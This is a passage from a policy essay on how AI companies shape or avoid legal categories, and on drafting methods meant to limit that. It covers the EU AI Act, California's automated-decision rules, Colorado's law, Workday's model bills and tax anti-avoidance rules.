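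| Exemptions for minor help in hiring and education | The 2021 proposal made every listed use high-risk | The Article 6(3) filter exempts some systems that don't materially influence a decision |

Sarah Chander of the digital rights network EDRi told Perrigo that OpenAI "got what they asked for". Daniel Leufer of Access Now, another digital rights group, said that an exemption added after September 2022 "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI".

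These documents show what OpenAI requested and when, but not why lawmakers agreed. Google and Microsoft had also argued that the main duties should fall on companies that apply AI to a high-risk use, not on those that build general-purpose systems. A Commission official said that OpenAI's staff had not explained at the June meeting what good regulation would look like. OpenAI said it had written the paper at policymakers' request. The record is therefore stronger evidence that the text changed in OpenAI's favor than that OpenAI caused the change.

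OpenAI's argument had some merit. A model that can write poems and recipes doesn't become a recruitment tool because someone could use it to rank CVs, and software that drafts a job description doesn't reject any applicants. But a small company that builds a hiring product on GPT-3 can't inspect the model's training, so if it bears most of the duties, some will fall on the firm least able to meet them.

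The final law was only a partial success for OpenAI because it created duties for general-purpose models that the 2021 proposal didn't contain. OpenAI supported a separate category for such models, according to its spokesperson. The Commission's 2026 draft guidelines could revive the company's original worry, because they would treat a general assistant as high-risk unless its provider clearly excludes the listed uses.

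### California: from "facilitate" to "replace"

The record is much better in California, where an agency has to explain changes to its draft rules. The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) writes rules on "automated decisionmaking technology" under the state's privacy law. Businesses that use this technology for significant decisions, such as hiring or lending, must tell people beforehand, explain the outcome on request and, with some exceptions, let them opt out.

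The definition in CPPA's *Draft Initial Statement of Reasons* (2024) covered any technology that uses personal information to carry out a decision, replace a person in making one, or "substantially facilitate" a person's decision. The final rules, which the agency's board adopted in July 2025, cover only technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. Technology meets the second test if a business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement.

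For a person's involvement to count, the reviewer must:

- know how to interpret and use the output;
- review and analyse it, along with any other relevant information;
- have the authority to make or change the decision.

The CV company's software would therefore fall outside the rules if a recruiter studied each score and CV, but not if the recruiter only clicked confirm. This test is stricter than the word "replace" suggests. As in New York, though, an applicant can't tell which the recruiter did.

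The CPPA estimated in its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* that 10% of the businesses covered by the privacy law, or 5,233 firms, would have to comply with the final rules on automated decisions. It said the new wording had "significantly reduced" the number affected, but it based the 10% on its own knowledge and expertise, not a survey. The agency's projected costs for this part of the rules fell by 83%, according to Privacy World's *Revised Draft California Privacy Regulations Lessen Impact on Business* (2025). The number of firms didn't necessarily fall by as much, because the agency also removed some of the work each firm has to do.

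Other changes besides the narrower definition contributed to the fall. The agency took insurance, criminal justice and essential goods and services off its list of significant decisions. It also dropped provisions that had applied the rules to behavioural advertising, some profiling of workers and students, and the training of certain systems. The agency's chair, Jennifer Urban, described the section on automated decisions as "cut to the bone".

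The CPPA stated that it changed the definition "in response to public comments" that recommended narrowing it to match other jurisdictions. This is direct evidence that submissions influenced the text, though the statement doesn't identify whose. In its February 2025 submission, the California Chamber of Commerce cited the voters' instruction to give attention to "the impact on business and innovation" (CalChamber, 2025). Governor Gavin Newsom had also urged caution, and wrote that he was pleased when the board told its staff in April to narrow the rules. The record doesn't show how much companies, trade groups and the governor each contributed to the change.

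The agency rejected some of what businesses asked for. One commenter wanted it to cover only fully automated systems, and the agency replied that the privacy law didn't limit it to those. Others wanted to restrict the definition to machine learning. The final definition doesn't mention AI, which led another commenter to worry that companies would claim their algorithms were AI and therefore exempt. The agency answered that the rules apply to any technology that does what they describe.

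### The case about calculators

The most persuasive objection from businesses was that broad terms cover ordinary tools. Almost any office software "facilitates" a decision in some sense. A manager might use a spreadsheet to add up interview marks, or a calculator to work out whether a tenant can afford the rent. Requiring a notice and an opt-out each time would create a lot of paperwork and protect few people.

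The CPPA had tried to deal with this in an earlier draft, which excluded calculators, databases, spreadsheets and similar tools as long as they did not execute a decision, replace human decision-making or substantially facilitate it. Under that draft, a business that used spreadsheet formulas to choose which employees to dismiss would still be covered by the rules.

Companies were right that this exclusion did little for them, because it did not apply to any tool that met the main definition. One commenter argued that a decision based solely on a calculator, "while perhaps not advisable", should be outside the rules. Even after the CPPA narrowed the definition, others complained that it could still cover "decades-old" business tools, such as software that checks who qualifies for a routine bonus. In *FSOR Appendix B*, a table of comments and replies, the agency defended this limit on the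 exclusion as necessary to stop businesses from using the listed tools to get around the rules.

The agency had the better argument on this point. An employee dismissed by a formula is no better off because the formula was in a spreadsheet. The calculator example justifies excluding tools that only do arithmetic for a person who then decides. It is a weaker reason to exclude software that ranks people and passes the ranking to a manager, but changing "facilitate" to "replace" excluded both from the definition.

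Critics told the agency that employers had already used minimal human involvement to avoid New York City's Local Law 144. They wanted the rules to cover systems that assist a decision, or at least those on which people rely heavily. The agency denied that a business could "self-certify out of coverage", because a business that misapplied the definition would be breaking the law. That is true, but enforcement still depends on someone discovering the violation.

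### Colorado's test that never applied

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in May 2024. It covered "high-risk" systems, meaning AI that made a consequential decision or was a "substantial factor" in making one, in areas such as employment, education, housing, lending and healthcare. Governor Jared Polis signed it despite having "reservations", according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026).

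The law was due to take effect in February 2026. Attempts to amend it in 2025 failed, but lawmakers postponed it to 30 June 2026. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that x.AI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged the law in court, and that a federal judge temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April. On 14 May Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, so no company had to apply the 2024 test.

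The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "automated decision-making technology" and covers tools that "materially influence" a consequential decision, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). In ordinary English, materially influencing a decision is much the same as being a substantial factor in it. Morrison Foerster (2026) says that the law "retains broad applicability", and Alston & Bird notes that, unlike its predecessor, it has no exemption for small businesses that use these tools.

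Most of the cuts were to companies' duties. Companies no longer have to carry out impact assessments, and the legislature abandoned the concept of "algorithmic discrimination", the basis of the old law. The remaining duties are mainly notice, record-keeping and human review. A firm has less reason to contest a definition that brings fewer duties, so the replacement may produce less arbitrage than the original would have, but it also gives applicants less protection.

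x.AI's lawsuit led to an order that blocked the old law, which is a documented effect. The causes of the legislature's new wording are harder to separate. A bipartisan committee recommended the changes, and Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) also mentions concern about overregulation and the Trump administration's opposition to state AI laws. Companies were not the only critics of the original, either. While the 2024 bill was before the legislature, Colorado's federation of labour unions opposed it because it relied on companies to report on themselves (Fortune (2024)).

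### Workday's "controlling factor"

Workday offered legislators a complete bill. The news site The Record obtained a confidential draft and found language closely resembling it in bills from California, Connecticut, Illinois, New York, Rhode Island and Washington. One line limited the duties to tools that a developer had specifically built and marketed, or that someone had specifically modified, to be "the controlling factor in making a consequential decision".

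Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, called this "a loophole that swallows the entire law" in The Record's *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI*. He and other critics argued that without independent audits, no employer would admit that software controlled its decisions. Workday replied that the law should distinguish decisions controlled by software from those in which an informed person uses AI's suggestions, stays in control and is accountable for the result. That distinction is reasonable if someone can check it, but Workday's model relied on impact assessments that companies could do themselves.

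In *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2026) traced the wording more systematically, comparing 1,804 state and federal bills with the model sentence by sentence. They called a bill highly similar if it closely matched at least ten of the model's sentences. Nine state bills did: three from 2023, five from 2024 and one from the first months of 2025. The researchers suggest that press coverage and opposition may have contributed to the decline. The American Civil Liberties Union, which co-published the paper, is a critic of the model, but anyone can repeat the comparison because the texts are public.

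Text matching can miss a company's influence on a bill or overstate it. Connecticut's bill fell below the ten-sentence threshold, yet its sponsor, Senator James Maroney, confirmed that he had considered Workday's ideas after its executives sent him the model legislation. A single borrowed definition can matter more than ten borrowed sentences about procedure. Bills in Illinois and Rhode Island met the threshold, but Workday says it did not lobby on AI in either state. Legislators copy from one another, so a company's wording can spread without its help. The Communications Workers of America, a union that opposes the "Workday Bills", counts them in at least 11 states in its *Model Legislation on AI in the Workplace* (2026).

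The clearest evidence comes from a bill in California's legislature, separate from the privacy agency's rules. The sponsor's press release quoted a Workday executive who was "pleased to have contributed to its development". Fortune reported that Workday endorsed the bill after lawmakers removed people's right to sue. Pluribus News' *Top tech firm pulls support for Calif. AI bill* reports that the company later withdrew its endorsement because of other amendments, so helping to write the bill did not give it control over the text.

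### One hiring tool under three tests

Suppose an employer buys the CV company's software and weights its score at 20% and an interview at 80%. Carla gets 90 from the software and 70 in the interview, while Dan gets 60 and 75. Dan does better in the interview, but Carla gets the job by 74 to 72 because of her software score, even though the interview counts for four times as much.

| How the employer uses the score | "Any" factor | "Substantial" factor | "Controlling" factor |
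| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rejects everyone below 60 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Gives it 20% of the marks | Covered | Covered, if changing the result is enough | Not covered |
| Uses it to decide which CVs to read first, then reads them all | Covered | Probably not covered | Not covered |

An "any factor" test is the hardest to escape, but it applies equally to the careful employer in the last row and the employer in the first, and it would also cover the spreadsheet that adds up the interview marks. A "controlling" test avoids that problem, but under it Carla and Dan get no notice that software decided between them.

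Workday's full wording was narrower than the table suggests, because it also depended on how the developer had built and marketed the tool. If the CV company's brochure described the score as advice for recruiters, the software might fall outside the law even at an employer that rejected everyone below 60. That employer might have only set a cut-off, without modifying the software.

Workday's language appeared in Connecticut's 2024 bill, but the employment law the governor signed in May 2026 uses a different test. From October 2027, employers must tell applicants in advance if they use such a tool as a "substantial factor", according to LexisNexis' *AI's Impact on Workplace Remains Focus for State Legislators*. Carla and Dan would probably get a notice under that law.

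## Drafting methods that make categories harder to leave

Workday offered state legislators wording that would have let a vendor stay outside a law by how it built and marketed its product. Drafters can also write laws so that these choices matter less. Tax authorities have used one of these methods for decades, but most of the AI versions are so new that nobody has enforced them.

### Clauses that forbid avoidance

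The European Union's Digital Markets Act, a 2022 law on large online platforms, puts extra duties on "gatekeepers", companies whose size and user numbers exceed set thresholds. A company could try to stay below a threshold by dividing one service into two. Article 13 therefore provides that a company "shall not segment, divide, subdivide, fragment or split" its services to circumvent the thresholds, whether by contractual, commercial, technical or other means.

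Suppose an app store has 50 million monthly users in the EU, above the threshold of 45 million. Its owner moves the games into a second store, and each store then has 30 million users. The Commission can demand information to find out whether the owner did this to avoid the law, and it can still name the owner a gatekeeper. The owner's best defence would be a genuine business reason, because the clause covers only splitting "in order to circumvent" the thresholds. Once a company is a gatekeeper, it may not do anything that undermines compliance, whatever its motive, and this includes how it designs a screen.

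Drafters use such broad wording because a company that loses one way of avoiding a rule can often find another. *The Digital Markets Act and the Whack-A-Mole Challenge* (Franck and Peitz, 2023) compares this problem to the fairground game. The Digital Markets Act also lets companies openly contest their status. In November 2025 Apple told the European Commission that Apple Ads and Apple Maps met the thresholds, but argued that neither was an important gateway between businesses and their customers. A company that can make this argument has less need to disguise its numbers. The Commission says it continuously looks for attempts at circumvention, but that is not yet evidence that Article 13 has stopped any.

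Canada's general anti-avoidance rule for income tax has a much longer record. Department of Finance Canada's *Modernizing and Strengthening the General Anti-Avoidance Rule*, a 2022 consultation paper, explains the three questions that decided whether it applied:

1. Did the transaction reduce, avoid or defer tax?
2. Did the taxpayer arrange it primarily for a genuine purpose other than saving tax? If so, the rule did not apply.
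3. Did it defeat the object, spirit and purpose of the provisions the taxpayer relied on?

Between 1988 and March 2021, auditors considered the rule in about 1,600 cases, and the tax authority applied it in about 80% of them. It was the main argument in half of those and a fallback in the rest. The authority used the rule to assess C$4.1 billion of tax over six years, though it will collect less. These figures cover the authority's own decisions, not court wins. The government also won four of the five domestic tax planning cases the Supreme Court had decided by 2023, according to the law firm Gowling WLG. A committee of officials screens proposed cases, which probably removes some weak ones and raises the success rate.

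One of those victories was about a definition. Canadian law restricts a company's use of its old tax losses after someone acquires control of it. Deans Knight, a company with large unused losses, gave an investor much the same power as a controlling shareholder without giving it control as the law defined it. The Supreme Court dismissed the company's appeal in May 2023 (Suarez, Goldbach and Egberts, *Deans Knight*, 2023). This is about the closest tax law comes to the case of a developer that keeps a product's function but avoids the legal term for it.

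The second question was the weak point, accounting for about 29% of the cases since 2005 in which courts refused to apply the rule. In one case, a judge thought a subsidiary of the grocery company Loblaw had misused the tax law, but that the rule could not apply because the subsidiary's main aim was to make money from an investment strategy. In another, Canadian Pacific borrowed Australian dollars to save tax, but the court decided the loan's primary purpose was to raise capital. The Department of Finance Canada points out that the rule might have applied if the company had borrowed first and restructured the loan later, even though the tax saving would have been the same.

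A similar test would cause the same trouble in AI law. The CV company could lose its case if it added the confirm button after a lawyer's warning, but win if its engineers had included the button from the start. Canada made its test easier to meet in June 2024, and saving tax now needs to be only one of a transaction's main purposes. TaxPage (2025) calls that year's amendments the most significant since the rule began. The AI Act has no general clause of this kind, only fines for providers that misclassify a system to circumvent the high-risk duties.

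### Triggers based on the company

A law can also apply to a company because of its size or spending, regardless of its models' properties. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose this approach for the risks of the most advanced AI. Their sample clause defines a "covered frontier developer" as anyone who spent over $1 billion on developing broadly capable AI models in the previous year or plans to in the current year.

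Some supporters of regulating AI companies rather than individual models argue that a compute threshold raises too many questions with several reasonable answers, such as whether to count a failed training run twice. They expect that developers would choose the answers that kept their models below the threshold, and that regulators would then have to audit training methods in detail without making anyone safer. A test based on a model's dangerous abilities would be worse in one respect, because it would give developers a reason not to look for those abilities. A company-based trigger also makes it less important to define where one model ends and the next begins. A covered developer could report regularly on new capabilities in anything it was training, storing or selling. The law could also cover risks that don't come from a particular model, such as poor protection of trade secrets or sabotage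 by an employee.

California's SB 53 combines both approaches. A compute threshold decides which developers the law covers, and its heavier duties fall on any covered developer that, "together with its affiliates", had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also uses a $500 million revenue threshold. Revenue and spending can give very different results:

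| Hypothetical company | California's revenue test | The $1 billion spending test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A developer with two sister companies, each earning $400 million and spending $700 million on models | Met, because affiliates' revenue counts | Met only if a court or regulator treats the sisters as one |
| A laboratory that spends $2 billion on training and has no product | Not met | Met |
| A retailer that earns $50 billion and spends $300 million on small models | Met, but the law doesn't apply because it has trained no frontier model | Not met |

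The first company shows how a developer could use its corporate structure to escape a carelessly written clause. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that other areas of law already deal with this: courts can disregard a sham company, linked businesses can count as one employer under labour law, and banking law includes tests for common control. They also expect evasion to be obvious, because so few companies work at the frontier. California's reference to affiliates is still safer than leaving the question to a court. But it wouldn't help if a developer licensed its model to an independent partner that collected the customers' payments, because that revenue would belong to the partner.

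The spending test also has a weakness, because its definition of the company still depends partly on a definition of the technology. The sample clause counts only spending on models meant to perform a "wide range of intellectual tasks", so accountants could argue about which projects qualify.

Ball and Ramakrishnan give more weight to the objection that their approach would miss smaller developers. If models well behind the frontier became able to help people make biological weapons, a law limited to the biggest spenders would leave out many dangerous products. They admit they have no very good answer. Their approach remains a proposal. The first prominent complaint under SB 53 concerned OpenAI, whose revenue is far above the law's threshold, so the complaint didn't test the revenue rule.

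### Judging what a system can produce

The AI Act's new ban on systems that make intimate images of people without their consent is the clearest attempt so far to stop a provider from relying on its stated purpose. The ban covers systems intended to make such images, as well as systems that lack adequate safeguards and whose design, training or capabilities make such images "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". The same test applies to child sexual abuse material.

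A company that sells a "nudification" app could rename it a body-art tool and delete every mention of nudity. An authority could ignore the new description and test the app with photographs. If the app undressed the person each time, the company would have to show that it had reasonable safeguards. A general image generator capable of making such pictures can stay on the market, provided its safeguards reliably prevent it from doing so.

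The recitals in the European Union's amending law list possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and acting on reports of abuse. The safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently less likely. Providers must also correct misuse that they observe or that people report.

The drafters anticipated several ways of avoiding the ban. Placing a real person's body in a fantasy landscape doesn't make the image unrealistic, because realism depends on how the system depicts the person, not on the setting. A provider whose system is intended to make nude images of identifiable people with their consent needs a reliable way to collect and demonstrate that consent, so a tick box for the user is unlikely to be enough.

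The ban depends on what a system can do "without requiring significant technical modification", which is harder to judge for open-source models. A provider can hardly rely on a filter that users can remove by deleting one line of code, but it has a much better defence if they would have to retrain the model. Many cases will fall between these two, and tools that make retraining easier could weaken that defence for a model the provider can no longer recall.

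Drafters could not easily copy this method for hiring software. An inspector can recognise a forbidden image, but a ranking of job applicants is ordinary text that almost any chatbot can write. A ban on every system that can produce one would cover most of the market. Laws based on capability are also unusual. Schwab and colleagues found that prohibitions in the 20 jurisdictions they studied concern what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. The image ban starts on 2 December 2026, so it has no enforcement record yet.

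### Duties for whoever changes a system

A provider could comply with the AI Act, sell its system to another company and let the buyer turn it into something riskier. Article 25 makes the buyer, or anyone else in the supply chain, the provider of a high-risk system in three situations:

- it puts its own name or trademark on the system, though a contract can allocate the duties differently;
- it makes a "substantial modification" and the system remains high-risk;
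- it changes the purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk.

A modification is substantial if the original assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the purpose that the provider assessed. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a think tank whose series had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, applies this to a retailer that buys software for ranking applicants to entry-level jobs:

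| Change | Is it substantial? |
| --- | --- |
| The retailer also assesses employees for promotion, adds their performance and attendance data, and analyses applicants' videos | Probably |
| The retailer uses the software for all its vacancies | Unclear |
| The retailer retrains it on the past year's applications, which slightly changes results for some demographic groups | Unclear |
| The retailer changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off in the vendor's own settings | Unclear |
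| The vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer one | Depends largely on whether the original assessment anticipated it |

The definition gives the vendor what CERRE calls a strategic choice. If the vendor assesses its software for every kind of job and a wide range of settings, its customers can change it a lot without becoming providers. If it assesses only entry-level jobs, it has less work, but its customers bear more risk. A vendor could also spread a large change over twenty small updates, none of them substantial on its own. CERRE suggests that regulators might periodically check whether such updates add up to a substantial modification, but notes that this would mean more work for providers.

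Article 25 also works poorly when several systems depend on each other. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one system to estimate the risks of surgery and a second to warn nurses when a patient gets worse. The vendor of the first system updates its risk scores as planned. The second system relies on those scores to set its alarms, so it may now miss patients in danger, although nobody has modified it.

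A vendor that clearly forbids high-risk uses doesn't have to help a customer that adapts its system for one. But CERRE points out that suppliers whose products become components of high-risk systems have a separate duty with no such exception, so the vendor might still have to help. This will have little practical effect until the high-risk duties begin.

### Amending a category without a new law

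Even a well-drafted category can stop matching the technology. LawAI, a legal research institute, calls this "governance misspecification" and counts compute thresholds among the legal proxies at risk of it. Legislators can let a regulator update the category. The AI Act, for example, allows the Commission to add uses to Annex III and change the threshold for systemic risk.

EU law lets the Commission amend only "non-essential" parts of a law without new legislation. It can add a use within one of the eight areas in the AI Act's Annex III, such as employment, but it can't create a ninth area. Under the Digital Markets Act, it can extend an existing duty to other listed services, but it has to propose legislation to add a new type of service. Before extending a duty, it must hold a market investigation, which can take 18 months, and then consult national experts. Parliament and the Council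 have at least two months to object and can revoke the power.

American agencies have the best-documented record of using powers to update regulatory categories. BIS rewrote its limits on chips in 2023 without new legislation, but took about a year to respond to Nvidia's A800. In 2026, BIS loosened its policy and the FDA relaxed its treatment of wellness products. A power to update a category therefore lets regulators loosen rules as well as tighten them, and gives companies another chance to lobby. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act require the Commission to specify, by August 2027, where it will reduce duties for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate to the same standard.

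US agencies also face a growing legal risk if they stretch an old definition to cover new AI models. They could lose because courts no longer defer to their readings of unclear statutes, or because the "major questions" doctrine requires clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* discusses both grounds.

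### The cost of open-ended rules

A company can check whether a chip's score is below 4,800 more easily than it can judge whether its safeguards are "adequate" or its design defeats a law's purpose. When it is unsure, it may drop a harmless product to be safe. The Department of Finance Canada says that many aggressive tax plans never go ahead because the anti-avoidance rule would probably apply. Nobody knows how many legitimate plans people abandoned for the same reason. The Canadian Chamber of Commerce (2023) called the government's proposals to strengthen the rule "a solution in search of a problem" and wanted it to apply only to clear cases of abuse.

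Britain's tax rule uses a narrower test. An arrangement is abusive only if it "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action", according to Ross Martin's *More GAAR Advisory Panel opinions in HMRC's favour*. A taxpayer can therefore win by showing that reasonable people might disagree about whether the arrangement was reasonable. The penalty for losing can reach 60% of the tax at stake.

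The GAAR Advisory Panel gives opinions on particular tax arrangements. Courts must take these opinions into account but don't have to follow them, as Tax Adviser's *A review of cases that have gone to the GAAR panel* explains. HMRC publishes them without names, so other taxpayers can use them as worked examples. In HMRC's *GAAR Advisory Panel opinion of 29 July 2026* (2026), the panel rejected a scheme for paying people in disguised form. It has also supported a taxpayer. Tax Journal's *GAAR panel delivers first opinion in favour of taxpayer* reports that the panel found no "contrived or abnormal" steps in one company's loan arrangements and thought the arrangements might have exposed a shortfall in the legislation.

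A similar panel for AI could publish opinions on the CV company's confirm button or its job-code sorter. Small companies would benefit most, because large ones can already pay lawyers for an opinion and afford to be wrong. The lists CERRE has requested, of changes that do and don't count as substantial, would help in the same way if engineers could understand them. But published examples also show companies where the limits are, so some will design products to resemble the approved ones.

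Advance rulings would tell a company before launch whether its system falls into a regulated category. The AI Act's closest equivalent is the regulatory sandbox, a programme in which a company develops and tests a system under a plan agreed with the authorities. Every member state must have one running by August 2027. The Commission's AI Office may set up another, with priority for smaller companies. A ruling would be only as reliable as the company's description of its product, so it should lapse if the product or its use changes. Authorities would also need enough technical staff to rule before the product was out of date.

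Open-ended rules also let officials decide much of what a law covers. The Digital Markets Act limits this discretion by requiring the Commission to disclose its preliminary findings and give the company at least 14 days to respond, and the Court of Justice can cancel a fine. American officials are considering a self-regulatory body instead, whose rules would bind every frontier developer. Lawfare argues that carefully designing the body's governance and its relationship with a supervising agency could answer the main criticisms, which are that the industry would capture it or that its rules would be stifling. Companies could appeal the body's decisions to that agency and then to a federal court.
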